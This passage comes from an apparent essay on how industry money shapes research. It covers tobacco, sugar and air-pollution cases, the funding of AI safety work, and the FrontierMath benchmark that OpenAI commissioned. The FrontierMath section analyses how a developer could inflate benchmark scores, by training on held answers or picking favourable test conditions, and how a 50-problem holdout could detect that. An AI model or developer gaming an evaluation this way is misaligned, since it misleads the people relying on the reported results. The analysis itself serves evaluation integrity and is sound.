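The Council helped the companies' public standing by letting them tell smokers that independent scientists were looking into the matter. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, quoted special-project scientists in its press releases without mentioning who had paid them. The special projects also supplied witnesses for court cases. Because lawyers ran the projects, the companies could argue that the work was protected as confidential communication between lawyers and clients. In one smoker's lawsuit, *Haines v. Liggett*, the plaintiff presented evidence that the industry had moved research likely to show that smoking was harmful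 into the special projects, where it could claim this protection.

The arrangement lasted for decades and then became evidence against the tobacco companies. In a civil racketeering case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Kessler held that the companies had schemed to defraud consumers. An appeals court upheld much of her decision in 2009. Kessler wrote that the industry's lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

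This case is the strongest support for the view that nonprofits shield companies, but the arrangement depended on secrecy as well as money. The Council funded both ordinary grants and special projects, under very different terms. An outsider who checked the names on its advisory board would have found reputable people but learned nothing about the special projects, which the board never saw.

### The Sugar Research Foundation's review of heart disease

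The sugar industry set up its research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco companies set up theirs. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) recounts that the tobacco committee hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

The foundation's best-known project was a literature review that it sponsored in 1965, written by the Harvard nutrition researchers McGandy, Hegsted and Stare. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists disagreed about whether fat or sugar in the diet did more to cause coronary heart disease. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, which Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published in 2016, used the foundation's internal documents to show that the foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles for it to include and received drafts. The review, published in the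 New England Journal of Medicine in 1967, named fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar and did not mention the foundation.

A literature review depends more on its authors' judgement than a drug trial does, because they decide which studies to include and how harshly to criticise each one. Kearns and colleagues say the Harvard team applied a double standard by judging the evidence against sugar more harshly.

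The review was almost ideal for the industry's public standing because it had Harvard authors, a leading journal and no visible connection to sugar. The industry used the same kind of help again in the 1970s. *In defense of sugar* describes how Amstar, then the largest sugar manufacturer, recruited an advisory council, with Stare as a key member, to help it answer attacks on sugar. In 1975 the Sugar Association, a trade group, released a supposedly independent publication on sugar in the diet, and its public relations campaign won an award the following year. The foundation seems to have wanted to influence doctors and dietary policy. There is less sign of a legal purpose, because the known documents don't show lawyers preparing witnesses as they did for the tobacco companies.

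Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, think critics have greatly exaggerated the importance of the episode. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their argument. The Harvard group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry heard about the work only after this, and then offered to fund a review. Journals did not require authors to disclose funding at the time, and food companies were paying scientists on both sides.

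Kearns and colleagues replied that the researchers' willingness to disappoint the dairy industry was irrelevant to whether they had treated sugar fairly. In the same issue of Science, Johns and Oppenheimer answered that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar industry's money. They also noted that the American Heart Association had already told Americans to eat less saturated fat.

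Johns and Oppenheimer seem right that the documents don't prove the foundation's money changed a conclusion. But the foundation didn't need to change anyone's mind. It found scientists whose results it already liked and paid them to write at length in a journal that doctors read, while its critics had to find their own funding. Sponsored research can favour the sponsor in this way even if every researcher is honest, and checking each study for errors won't reveal the bias.

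### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International took a more open approach in 2017, when it publicly promised $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million, to create the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose stated goal was to eliminate smoking. *Heated tobacco products* links the gift to the company's plans for devices that heat tobacco without burning it, which the foundation promoted as less harmful than cigarettes.

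The foundation was legally separate from the company and described itself as independent. According to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, however, its governing documents made the company's funding conditional on work towards the foundation's stated goals, which matched the company's own agenda. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, followed its activities from 2017 to 2021 and saw marked similarities to earlier corporate attempts to influence science, including the production of industry-friendly research. Most people who have studied the foundation work in tobacco control and had reason to distrust it from the start, but the funding condition is in the foundation's own documents.

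If the company hoped to improve its public standing, it largely failed. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada announced that they would not work with the foundation. A year later the foundation proposed a partnership to the executive board of the World Health Organization (WHO), and 120 organisations and 182 individuals urged the WHO to refuse. *Public health round-up* reports that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, refused and told governments to do the same.

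Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the foundation a "legitimising veil" and an attempt to get around this article. If officials had accepted the foundation as an independent scientific body, research that Philip Morris paid for could have reached people who were supposed to keep the company at a distance. Nearly all public bodies refused to accept it, because of its funding rather than its arguments.

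They could refuse quickly because they had agreed on a rule in advance. The drawback of such a rule is that it rejects good studies along with bad ones. Heated tobacco might be less harmful than cigarettes, and boycotting the foundation can't establish whether it is.

### The Health Effects Institute

Research on air pollution provides the strongest evidence that industry money need not decide the result. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how vehicle emissions affect people's health. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) explains that the institute typically gets half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles and engines. The institute sets its own priorities and reaches its own conclusions. An independent board of directors governs it, and separate scientific committees handle research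 and review.

In the 1990s two large studies linked early death to fine particles, tiny specks of pollution that come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults and found a difference of 17% between the most and least polluted areas. In 1997 the EPA relied on both when it set new national limits on fine particles.

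The limits threatened to be expensive, especially for power plants that burned fossil fuels. Industry representatives and members of Congress questioned the methods and demanded the data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so they refused to publish the records, and critics accused them of "secret science", as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then invited the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. It went about the job as follows:

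1. The institute's board appointed a panel of nine experts. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but not people who had taken a public position. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence.
2. The panel invited applications and received 13. It looked for conflicts of interest on either side, including advocacy on the pollution limits, close ties to the original researchers and authorship of the EPA's own assessment. It chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
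3. Everyone involved signed an agreement that gave the team the original data, protected the participants' privacy and specified who owned what.
4. The institute presented the plan of analysis for public comment in April 1998.
5. A separate panel reviewed the results. The institute published them along with that panel's commentary and a response from the original researchers.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors, none of which changed the results much. Critics from the industry had hoped this work would undermine the findings, but the relative risks (another name for risk ratios) came out very slightly higher. The team calculated 1.28 instead of 1.26 for the Six Cities study, and 1.18 instead of 1.17 for the American Cancer Society study.

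The team then tried other methods and added variables that the original researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and death remained, but it weakened in some of these tests. It shrank when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for the similarity in air and death rates between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link fell substantially but remained statistically significant when the team allowed for the decline in pollution over the years. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths. The report gave industry some useful arguments, but did not reach the conclusion industry wanted.

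The institute kept publishing unwelcome findings. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports a longer analysis of the American Cancer Society data, which suggested that the effect of particle pollution on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than scientists had thought. A later study of 68.5 million older Americans found higher mortality even where pollution was below the legal limit, according to RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects*.

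This case suggests that funders with opposing interests and a panel that neither side controls can produce an answer that is hard for either side to dismiss. It doesn't show that industry money is harmless. The institute's other main funder, the EPA, had just based a major rule on the two studies and had good reason to want them confirmed. The reanalysis pleased only one side. Power companies also had something to lose, and may have cared more about the result than vehicle makers did.

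The institute also had an advantage unrelated to its funding. Harvard and a charity held the data and wanted the reanalysis, so no vehicle maker could have stopped it by withholding the records.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The choice of comparator can affect AI evaluations in almost the same way. A developer can ask an evaluator to compare its new model with its last one instead of with a safer rival, or to test the model without the tools that customers will give it. These choices can favor the developer even if the evaluator does the work flawlessly. Cochrane found that ordinary quality checks miss the funding effect, so people who judge an AI evaluation by its methods alone may miss it too.

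As with the sugar review, a developer that can choose among evaluators can pick one whose outlook it already likes, without ever asking for a particular result. Early access to drafts is harder to judge. Tobacco companies used it to influence what scientists published, but an AI developer may need it to protect trade secrets or to keep instructions for an attack out of print. A developer with the right to redact a report could use it for either purpose, and readers who see only the final version can't tell which.

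Cochrane's estimate that industry-funded trials were 27% more likely to report favorable results can't be applied to AI safety reports funded by developers. Cochrane could draw on thousands of trials that followed similar rules and mostly declared their funding. AI has only a handful of evaluators, and the models they test change every few months, so nobody can yet calculate a comparable ratio.

Access to the product also differs between tobacco and AI research. Any scientist could buy cigarettes and study them, regardless of what the Council for Tobacco Research did, but an unreleased AI model is available only from the company that built it. Some proposals for AI oversight copy the Health Effects Institute's structure, but shared funding alone would not give evaluators access to unreleased models.

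The biggest difference between AI and these other industries may be what the funders want. The tobacco companies denied a danger they had acknowledged in their own documents, and a drug company running a large trial nearly always hopes its product will look good. AI developers have mixed motives. A developer wants reassuring results before it releases a model, but a report that the model is alarmingly capable can impress investors or support regulations that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. When a developer commissions a private test to find faults before its customers do, it has the same reason to want a harsh result as a drug company running an animal study.

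Other funders may prefer alarming results. Many donors support AI safety work because they believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they may see an evaluator that keeps finding nothing wrong as a poor use of money. The evaluator can notice this without being told. Tobacco research had little such opposing money. The European Environment Agency observes that sponsoring and publicising research is expensive, so companies can be expected to do most of it. The imbalance is smaller in AI evaluation, where large grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving also pay for the work. An evaluator such as METR that refuses company money removes that source of pressure but may still face pressure from donors.

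Before looking at the findings of each evaluation, anyone trying to repeat Cochrane's work for AI would therefore need to write down which result each funder would have preferred. Drug researchers can usually skip this step.

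## Who pays for AI safety research, and which questions get asked

A company can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, even if every study it pays for is sound. This is the agenda effect. Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot harms teenagers, but funds fifty studies of whether AI could help someone make a virus. Even if all fifty were correct, they wouldn't show whether the chatbot harms teenagers. Cochrane's reviewers can't detect this effect in their work on drug trials, because they can only compare studies that somebody carried out.

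Critics of AI safety research say that company money goes more to technical work on future models than to research on present harms or on limits on the companies. The sums were small until recently but are growing very quickly, and most of the new money comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Where the money comes from

The AI Safety Fund is the developers' joint grant program. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced more than $5 million in grants from the fund to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum called the review rigorous but didn't name the reviewers. Applications had closed five months before the Forum took over the fund from the Meridian Institute, so it is unclear which organization chose the projects.

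OpenAI's nonprofit parent made 22 grants worth $7.61 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, which draws on the nonprofit's tax filing. They included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley for "superalignment", OpenAI's word for controlling AI that is much more capable than people. None of the grants with a stated purpose covered general running costs.

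That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this was unrelated to safety research, since the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community groups that December.

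In 2026 the Foundation moved into safety funding on a much larger scale. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from AI's risks. It also expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead. The Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of its stake in OpenAI, so if research it funded drove customers away from OpenAI, the Foundation's own wealth would shrink too.

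OpenAI the company contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI paid for about a fifth of that. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies and philanthropies also support the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that its grant would not influence how the Institute chose projects. This is credible because the grant paid for additional projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed.

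Some companies offer in-kind support. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, provides stipends, technical support and access to models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The form of support can limit which questions get studied, because Tinker credits are no use to a researcher who wants to interview people rejected by hiring software.

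Personal giving by Anthropic's staff could soon exceed all of this. The company went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. The seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but they can change their minds. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

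Nobody knows how much of the employees' pledges and the company's match will go to AI safety, and a good deal may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. But one per cent of that money would be about $760 million, compared with the roughly $10 million the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

### How sponsors influenced the agenda in health research

The sugar industry's response to tooth decay is an unusually clear example of the agenda effect. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt reconstructed this response from industry papers of the 1960s and 1970s. The industry could not deny that sugar damages teeth, so it funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque. It also sent a report to the US National Institute of Dental Research, which was planning a national programme on tooth decay. The institute's call for proposals incorporated 78% of the report, and its priorities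 left out research that could have hurt sugar sales.

The industry's influence on research did not depend on false results, and a vaccine against tooth decay would have been useful. The industry also influenced how a public body spent public money, so counting only the studies that a company pays for can understate its effect on the research agenda.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial distraction" for industry-backed research into other causes of a harm linked to the sponsor's product. Coca-Cola funds extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are real causes, but the sponsor benefits because people hear more about them and less about its product.

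The term "industrial selection" describes what happened in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Scientists disagreed about methods, and some methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Drug companies funded only the scientists who used those methods. With more money, these scientists often became prominent and could influence what others studied and how.

These are case histories, and historians look for them where they already suspect sponsor influence. They show that sponsors can redirect a field, but not how often they do. There is no estimate of this comparable to Cochrane's for favourable results.

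### What researchers have measured in computing

The best-known figures on company ties in computing come from a 2020 study in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined professors at a handful of prestigious universities. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports their finding that 88% of the AI faculty and 97% of the ethics faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

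These percentages are easy to overinterpret, partly because a job held many years earlier counts the same as a current grant. Technology companies also recruit heavily from prestigious departments, so the figures are probably lower at other departments. Most importantly, the study measured contact with companies, not choice of subject. The ethics faculty had the most contact and still worked on ethics, though the money may have affected which ethical questions they asked.

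Hiscott also cites a 2022 analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only two of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology. This suggests that the field had little interest in harm, but the figure alone can't establish whether company money was the reason.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say social media companies moved research away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, four outside laboratories were to receive data about teenage users but could not ask which posts the teenagers had seen.

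Meta's own researchers found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Outside laboratories could not check those figures, however good their work was. Meta limited the research agenda by withholding data, which it could have done without paying anyone.

The argument rests mainly on examples, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tried to count undisclosed funding. Meta's research blog named more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, a database of academic work, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from Meta or Facebook. The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and some recipients may not have published anything from their grants. The team also found individual academics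 who had failed to disclose company ties. Such omissions make it hard to use published papers to compare the topics that different funders support.

### Do current AI safety grants fit the criticism?

The table shows who chooses the projects in five schemes, and which subjects the funders name.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Unnamed reviewers | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |
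| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with expert advisers | Keeping AI systems reliable and under human control |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | The Foundation | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Thinking Machines Lab's credits | The company | Safer open models, alignment failures, measuring and forecasting risk |
| Anthropic employees' donations | Each donor, sometimes through an adviser | Any cause |

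The AI Safety Fund fits the critics' description best. Besides Apollo Research's work on scheming, its 11 projects include automated tests for biological risks and an evaluation of cybersecurity risks from agents that operate computers. No project title mentions discrimination, jobs, privacy or the conduct of developers. The fund had also invited proposals on synthetic content, which would include faked pictures of real people, but none of the funded projects' titles refers to it, perhaps because nobody submitted a good proposal.

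Still, most of these projects test what AI systems can already do or how to defend against them, so "future models" is not quite the right description. One, at Morgan State University, compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Cybersecurity is a present problem, so it would be odd to count research on it as a way to avoid studying present harms.

The larger commitments of 2026 fit less well with the criticism that AI companies want people to ignore present harms. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought success depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that the Foundation now sees this as only one part of the work. The Foundation plans to fund independent research on how AI affects young people's learning, development and relationships. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's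 effects on the labour market, about 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

How funders frame the subject still matters. Research on young people could help families and schools decide when children should use a chatbot, or it could show that chatbots need to be redesigned. Zaremba mentions both uses. If nearly all the money went to advice for parents, the funding would look a lot like Coca-Cola's focus on exercise.

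The critics have a stronger case about research on limiting the companies themselves. Zaremba calls for independent institutions to evaluate models, which could constrain developers. But neither the AI Safety Fund's project titles nor the Foundation's four areas include research on whether to slow AI development, or on developers' lobbying and market power. Anthropic has paid for advocacy on limits, and announced that its support for Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, had reached $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). But a company can choose an advocacy group whose policies it already likes, whereas an open-ended study might recommend something it doesn't.

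Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a similar worry about staff donations. One commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, might instead doubt that the campaign will work, and outsiders can't tell from a rejection which reason is true.

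Measuring a funder's effect on which questions get asked would first require a record of every proposal it received, including the subject, cost and decision. Success rates could then be compared by subject, ideally with those of a fund whose reviewers had no ties to developers. This comparison would still miss people who never applied. A call for work on biosecurity attracts proposals on biosecurity, so most of the agenda is set before review begins. It would therefore also help to track whether researchers who won company grants changed subject more often than similar researchers who didn't.

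The public record of AI safety funding has large gaps. The AI Safety Fund has published the titles of its winning projects but not of the 90 or more proposals it turned down. US charities list their grants in tax filings, usually after a long delay and with only a few words on the purpose. Gifts from AI company employees will be harder to trace, particularly if they pass through donor-advised funds, which let people give shares now and choose the charities later.

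### Other reasons for the same agenda

Funders may care about catastrophic risk for the same reasons as the researchers they support. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving's predecessor was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ben Mann, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. The concern predates these companies, so their money can't have created it. Hiscott mentions a more cynical reading, in which company leaders stress the dangers so that regulators will see them as the only people able to manage those dangers. That may be true of some leaders, but it doesn't explain the earlier donations.

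Even sincere donors can narrow the range of questions a field studies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor and now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". This may well be the most practical approach, but a donor who accepts it has little reason to fund a study of whether companies should slow down. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged a version of this problem, saying that it holds a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety and asking other donors to "correct our blind spots".

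A second reply is that public money is scarce. The AI Safety Fund could support only about one proposal in ten, and the UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run another programme like the Alignment Project in 2026. Without OpenAI's contribution, some projects would probably have gone unfunded. This is a good reason for a researcher to accept a company grant, but if anything scarcity increases funders' influence on the research agenda, because a researcher with only one possible funder has to study the questions that funder will pay for.

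Researchers also choose subjects for reasons unrelated to grants. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders can contribute more through theory and new concepts. Outsiders without such resources might end up doing theory regardless of who funded them. Hiscott cites a finding that AI papers written entirely by industry authors are about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written entirely by academics, which gives ambitious academics a reason to follow industry's interests even without taking its money.

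The Alignment Project can't be used to separate these explanations, even though a government institute had made alignment its subject before OpenAI contributed. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also among its backers, and the institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its choice of subject can't show what a public funder without ties to developers would have chosen.

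## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by a company it tested

In 2024 OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then announced that its new model had set the record on it. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that it disclosed too little about OpenAI's role to the public and to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained its models on the answers, but Epoch AI's safeguard could have detected only a large advantage.

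The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them using text from the web. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, they range from undergraduate exercises to research questions, with the hardest in a separate group called Tier 4. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a number or formula, which a computer checks. This makes marking easy and objective, but a model that had memorised the answers could score 100% without doing any mathematics.

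### From the release to the complaints

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and existing models could solve at most 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that it scored 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not say in the footnote who owned the problems or who could see them.

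In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI known as Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement, according to Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI*. The contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the math problems by email to keep AI companies from obtaining them. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the mathematicians had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access.

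The contributors had reason to care about OpenAI's involvement even if it never misused the problems. Some might have refused to work for OpenAI, or asked a company for more money than they would ask of a nonprofit. Others probably thought they were helping to warn the world about fast progress in AI. But a developer that can run a good test whenever it likes can also use it to speed up that progress.

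Outside critics were more concerned about the score. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who said OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems directly or on similar ones it had generated.

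### What the contract allowed

Epoch AI set out the terms later that month. It had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives these terms for the main set:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can read them all.
- OpenAI also receives the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising.
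- Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI may not give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch AI kept its freedom to publish test results, which many people would consider the most important term, but gave up ownership of the problems and control over disclosure. It asked to name OpenAI before the November release and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, journalists and researchers discussed FrontierMath as an independent test because OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tested, had not yet allowed Epoch AI to disclose the funding.

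Epoch AI at first blamed the contract more than it did later. When the complaints began, its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. According to the later page, the contract never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that "an AI company" was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. But in that case Epoch AI, rather than OpenAI, was responsible for many contributors not knowing that an AI company was involved. Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open with contributors.

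The early statements also conflicted about the holdout set. Besiroglu said it already allowed Epoch AI to check OpenAI's results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it and could not vouch for the 25% until they had tested o3 themselves. The later page supports Glazer's account, so when OpenAI announced its record, Epoch AI had no finished holdout set to check it against.

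### The promise not to train on the problems

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to use the problems for training. Epoch AI's page on the contract doesn't mention the promise. If the promise had been written down, Epoch AI could have sued over a breach, and an employee who knew of one would have had a clear violation to report, though outsiders still couldn't have seen what OpenAI did with the problems.

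OpenAI had not answered a question about training when Meyer wrote his article. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, then said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1, "at all". His statement went further than the verbal promise, because it also ruled out using the problems to choose between versions of a model. It is plausible, since OpenAI could have had the problems for only a few months before it announced o3.

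Glazer personally believed the score was genuine and thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this naive. A scientist caught faking a result loses their career, Romer argued, but a company competing to dominate a market may only need people to believe a false claim for a short time. Romer is right that the incentive exists, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI also had a reason to keep the problems out of training, because it couldn't use a contaminated benchmark to measure whether its own models were improving.

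### What 50 held-back problems can detect

If a model has learned the answers to the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds, it should do better on those than on the other 50. Some difference will arise by chance, so Epoch AI would need to know how large a gap to treat as suspicious.

Suppose that a model's true score is 25% and that both sets are equally hard. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap between the two scores would typically vary by luck, is:

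√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = √0.0045 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

At the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points. A model that solved 68 of the 250 problems (27.2%) and 7 of the 50 (14%) would just exceed that threshold. If it solved one fewer of the 250 and one more of the 50, the gap would no longer be significant.

This is enough to catch a gross fraud. If o3's whole improvement over earlier models had come from stolen answers, it would have scored about 25% on the 250 problems but solved perhaps one of the 50 (2%), a gap of 23 points that would have been hard to explain away.

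The test is poor at detecting a smaller advantage. Suppose a model that could solve a quarter of the problems without help had also memorised 20 of the 250 answers. It would have solved about five of those 20 anyway, so it would gain about 15 problems, or 6 percentage points, and Epoch AI would most likely see nothing unusual. Even a true advantage of 13 points would exceed the threshold only about half the time.

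The calculation assumes that the two sets of problems are equally difficult. If the 50 problems happen to be harder, a model will appear to have benefited from access to the other answers even when it didn't, and if they are easier, the scores may hide a real advantage. Epoch AI could reduce this problem by choosing the 50 at random within each level of difficulty, or by testing a rival's model on both sets. If the rival has never seen any of the answers, its model's scores should differ between the sets only if the sets differ in difficulty.

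Romer's more basic objection was that OpenAI could read the 50 problems even though it lacked the solutions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI had advertised payments of roughly $300 to $1,000 for each problem, so buying 50 solutions would have cost OpenAI very little. The holdout therefore protects better against carelessness, such as a file of answers ending up in the training data, than against deliberate cheating. Cheating would also have required several people to keep quiet.

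A holdout also can't detect an advantage gained by using the other problems to guide development. OpenAI could test dozens of experimental models on the 250 problems and keep the training methods that worked best. If those methods made the models better at mathematics in general, scores would rise on both sets. The final score would be accurate, but OpenAI would have had a development tool that its competitors lacked, since they had to wait for Epoch AI to test their models.

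### Epoch AI's own test of o3

Romer's prediction that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently was wrong, at least for the version the public could use. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its results two days later. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model scored about 10%, while o4-mini, a smaller and newer OpenAI model, scored between 15% and 19%.

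Several differences between the two tests could explain why o3 lost more than half its score:

- OpenAI had tested an unreleased version in December, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem.
- OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and organise its work.
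- OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that roughly matched Epoch AI's result, according to a report republished by BusinessGhana. A careful reader could have seen that the 25% score was the best case, but most headlines used only that number.

The drop is, if anything, weak evidence against cheating. A model that had memorised the answers would need little computing power to repeat them, so it should have kept most of its score when OpenAI gave it less computing power. The drop does show that a developer with its own copy of a benchmark can choose the test conditions and announce the result months before anyone else can check it.

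The same thing happened with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of the problems with a programming tool, and Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment on the difference: "We lack full insight into their methods." Gaps this large are unusual. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own measurements. FrontierMath may be more sensitive to test conditions because a model can compute for hours on one problem.

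### Results on the held-back problems

Epoch AI has since published separate scores for the held-back problems. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, on stricter terms. OpenAI has 28 of the tier's original 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. This answers Romer's objection, since OpenAI can't pay anyone to solve problems it has never seen.

The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In the GPT-5 Pro row, a problem counts as solved if the model solved it in either of two attempts.

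| OpenAI model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-back problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 11% (3 of 28) | 25% (5 of 20) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% (of 237) | 42% (of 53) |

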